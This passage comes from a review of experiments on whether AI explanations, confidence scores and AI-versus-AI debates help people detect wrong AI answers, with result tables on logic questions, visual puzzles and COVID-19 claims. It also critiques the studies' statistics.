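| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations beat its accuracy of 60%. They accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. The probabilities were little use as a warning, since ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

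Unlike most explanations in the research on wrong verdicts, these covered every answer option. The prompt asked ChatGPT-5 to comment briefly on each option and say how it related to the argument. The students saw the text unedited, so they could compare its comments on the answer it chose with those on the others. Fok and Weld had predicted something like this. If a system names the nearest of three exits from a maze, they wrote, a route to that exit won't help much in checking the answer, but routes to all three will.

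LSAT questions also contain everything needed to answer them, because each one gives a short argument and asks what follows from it or what would weaken it. A student can check the model's explanation against the question, just as a reader could check it against a source the model supplied. Claims about the world seldom come with everything needed to check them.

Each group had only 20 students answering four questions, so the 47.5% represents 38 of 80 judgments. A rough test of the difference from the group given the answer alone gives a p-value of about 0.01, but the difference from the group given expert explanations could easily be chance. Cohen and colleagues print the same test result for recovery and for accuracy, so one of them is probably a copying mistake. They also had no group without help, so it isn't clear whether the explanations made students better at these questions than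 they would have been alone.

The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles, where people choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes from eight options. The 100 students were again in groups of 20, and the AI was again right on six of ten items. Students scored 24.6% alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with AI support. Those who saw explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, often agreed with the AI when it was right (84.2%) but recovered least often when it was wrong (16.2%). Students who saw the probabilities computed by a different model trained on such puzzles recovered 37.5% of the time, but the differences in recovery were not quite significant (p = 0.055).

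In an earlier experiment with the same type of puzzle, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either an explanation by Claude or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced a different model. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and stayed about the same (48.8%) after the explanation or heatmap. Confidence rose only at the last step. When the AI was wrong, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after they saw its reasons.

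Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal explanation of a picture is hard to use because the reader has to translate it back into shapes and positions. By the cost-benefit account, checking the explanation would then take about as much effort as solving the puzzle. But the two tasks also differed in the model, the prompt and the number of options. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude only for the best choice and three or four lines of reasoning, so the wrong explanations argued for a single answer.

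### Debates about contested claims

In an AI debate, unlike in a two-sided explanation, each side can answer the other, which might expose an invented fact that a reader would miss. Researchers have proposed that people use debate to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, on the theory that a falsehood is harder to defend against a capable opponent than to state unopposed.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared AI debate with a single AI adviser on 121 claims about COVID-19, with labels based on scientific articles. From 650 candidates on Prolific, they selected 34 people whose views matched the scientific consensus and 34 who were sceptical of it. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for "true" and "false" over three rounds, citing reference sources, and the participant could question either one. The single adviser,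 also GPT-4o, argued for a side chosen at random. Participants judged each claim before and after the debate or advice.

After a debate, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. After a conversation with the single adviser, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The final 10-point difference was significant, but most of it came from people with mainstream views, whose accuracy dropped to 55.9% with the adviser. Among sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

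When the single adviser argued against a correct answer, about half of participants gave it up (49.3% kept it). When it argued against a wrong answer, 74.7% gave it up. The truth therefore had an advantage, as it did when GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 argued with confident people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

The comparison favors debate, because an adviser that argues for a random side is right only half the time. People's pooled accuracy was about 84% when the adviser argued for the truth and about 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If the adviser is right on a share p of claims, people's accuracy would be 0.84p + 0.37(1 − p), which passes the 70.1% for debate once p is above about 70%. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, explanations overtook passages at about the same level of model accuracy. People would probably trust a better adviser more, so this threshold is approximate.

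Debates are also too long for most people who want to check a headline. Each session had three rounds of argument and lasted about 11 minutes, while people who read one of GPT-3.5's explanations needed about one minute per claim.

The advantage of debate is less clear in other studies. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts (2023)*, judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read in full. They were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after advice from one person. When AI replaced the people, judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after advice from a single AI. The AI debaters quoted less than half as much from the story as the human debaters did and often repeated themselves, so the judges had little evidence to compare.

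In the newest test, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger model and ran five experiments with 507 people in total. The model, Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, late 2025), argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific developments, such as whether mirror life raises safety concerns. Each person read one debate. By design, about half of them started with a false general belief about the topic.

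Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028), while a single adviser made no difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). However, the debate group started below chance, and its final accuracy is not clearly better than guessing if the group had 92 people, as the percentages suggest. Its final 9-point lead over the single-adviser group could also be due to chance. Carro and colleagues say the benefit transferred to related questions that people had not read about, but the gain there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, has a p-value of 1.0.

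The debaters in the COVID-19 experiment could cite reference articles, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 had to rely on what it had learned in training. That may be why people ended up so much less accurate in the newer experiment, although the questions and participants also differed. When neither side of a debate about an obscure fact can cite a source, the reader has only two confident accounts to compare.

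### Why some explanations exposed errors and others hid them

The next table compares how often people answered correctly when the AI was wrong, first when they saw only its answer and then when they also saw an explanation. The number of answer options differs between tasks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Task and explanation | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
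| Trivia, GPT-4o (Kim and colleagues) | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| Exam problems, one-sided (Palod and colleagues) | 45.8% | 42.0% |
| Exam problems, two-sided (Palod and colleagues) | 45.8% | 53.1% |
| Visual puzzles (Cohen and colleagues) | 33.7% | 33.7% |
| Logic questions, comment on each option (Cohen and colleagues) | 27.5% | 47.5% |

The clearest gain came on the task where readers could check the reasoning against the page in front of them. On the trivia questions, readers had nothing to check an explanation against, so they could catch an error only if the explanation contradicted itself. The exam problems were in between, because whether readers could check an explanation depended on their training. A full solution to a maths problem contains every step, so a trained mathematician could check it line by line, but most of these readers could not.

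Before showing people the AI's answer to a problem, Palod and colleagues asked whether they could solve it themselves. Those who said they couldn't judged 46.7% of answers correctly with only the answer, and 56.7% with a two-sided explanation. Those who said they knew the solution judged 80.0% correctly with only the answer and 61.5% with a two-sided explanation. The second group was small, so the drop may be chance, but arguments against a correct answer could well make someone who had it right doubt themselves.

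In the COVID-19 experiment, people with mainstream views and sceptics were about equally accurate at the start. When a wrong adviser argued against a correct answer, 39.5% of the mainstream group kept it, compared with 60.9% of the sceptics. Sceptics may have trusted the AI less, although they accepted its correct arguments almost as often (72.1% against 77.5%). People's confidence in a particular answer protected them more predictably than their general views did. A single adviser talked 40.7% of the least confident people out of a correct answer, compared with 26.7% of the most confident.

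The quality of a wrong argument also matters, and it may be the only clue for readers with no source. People rated 56.5% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning traces as helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged correctly 55.8% of the time. When they didn't, they accepted it only 35.6% of the time and judged correctly 66.7% of the time. An awkward trace seems to have worked as a warning. One-sided explanations, which DeepSeek V3 wrote after the fact to justify the answer, were rated helpful most often (83.0%), and readers accepted the most wrong answers when shown them. If a model writes a smooth justification for every answer, readers who can't check the facts lose that warning.
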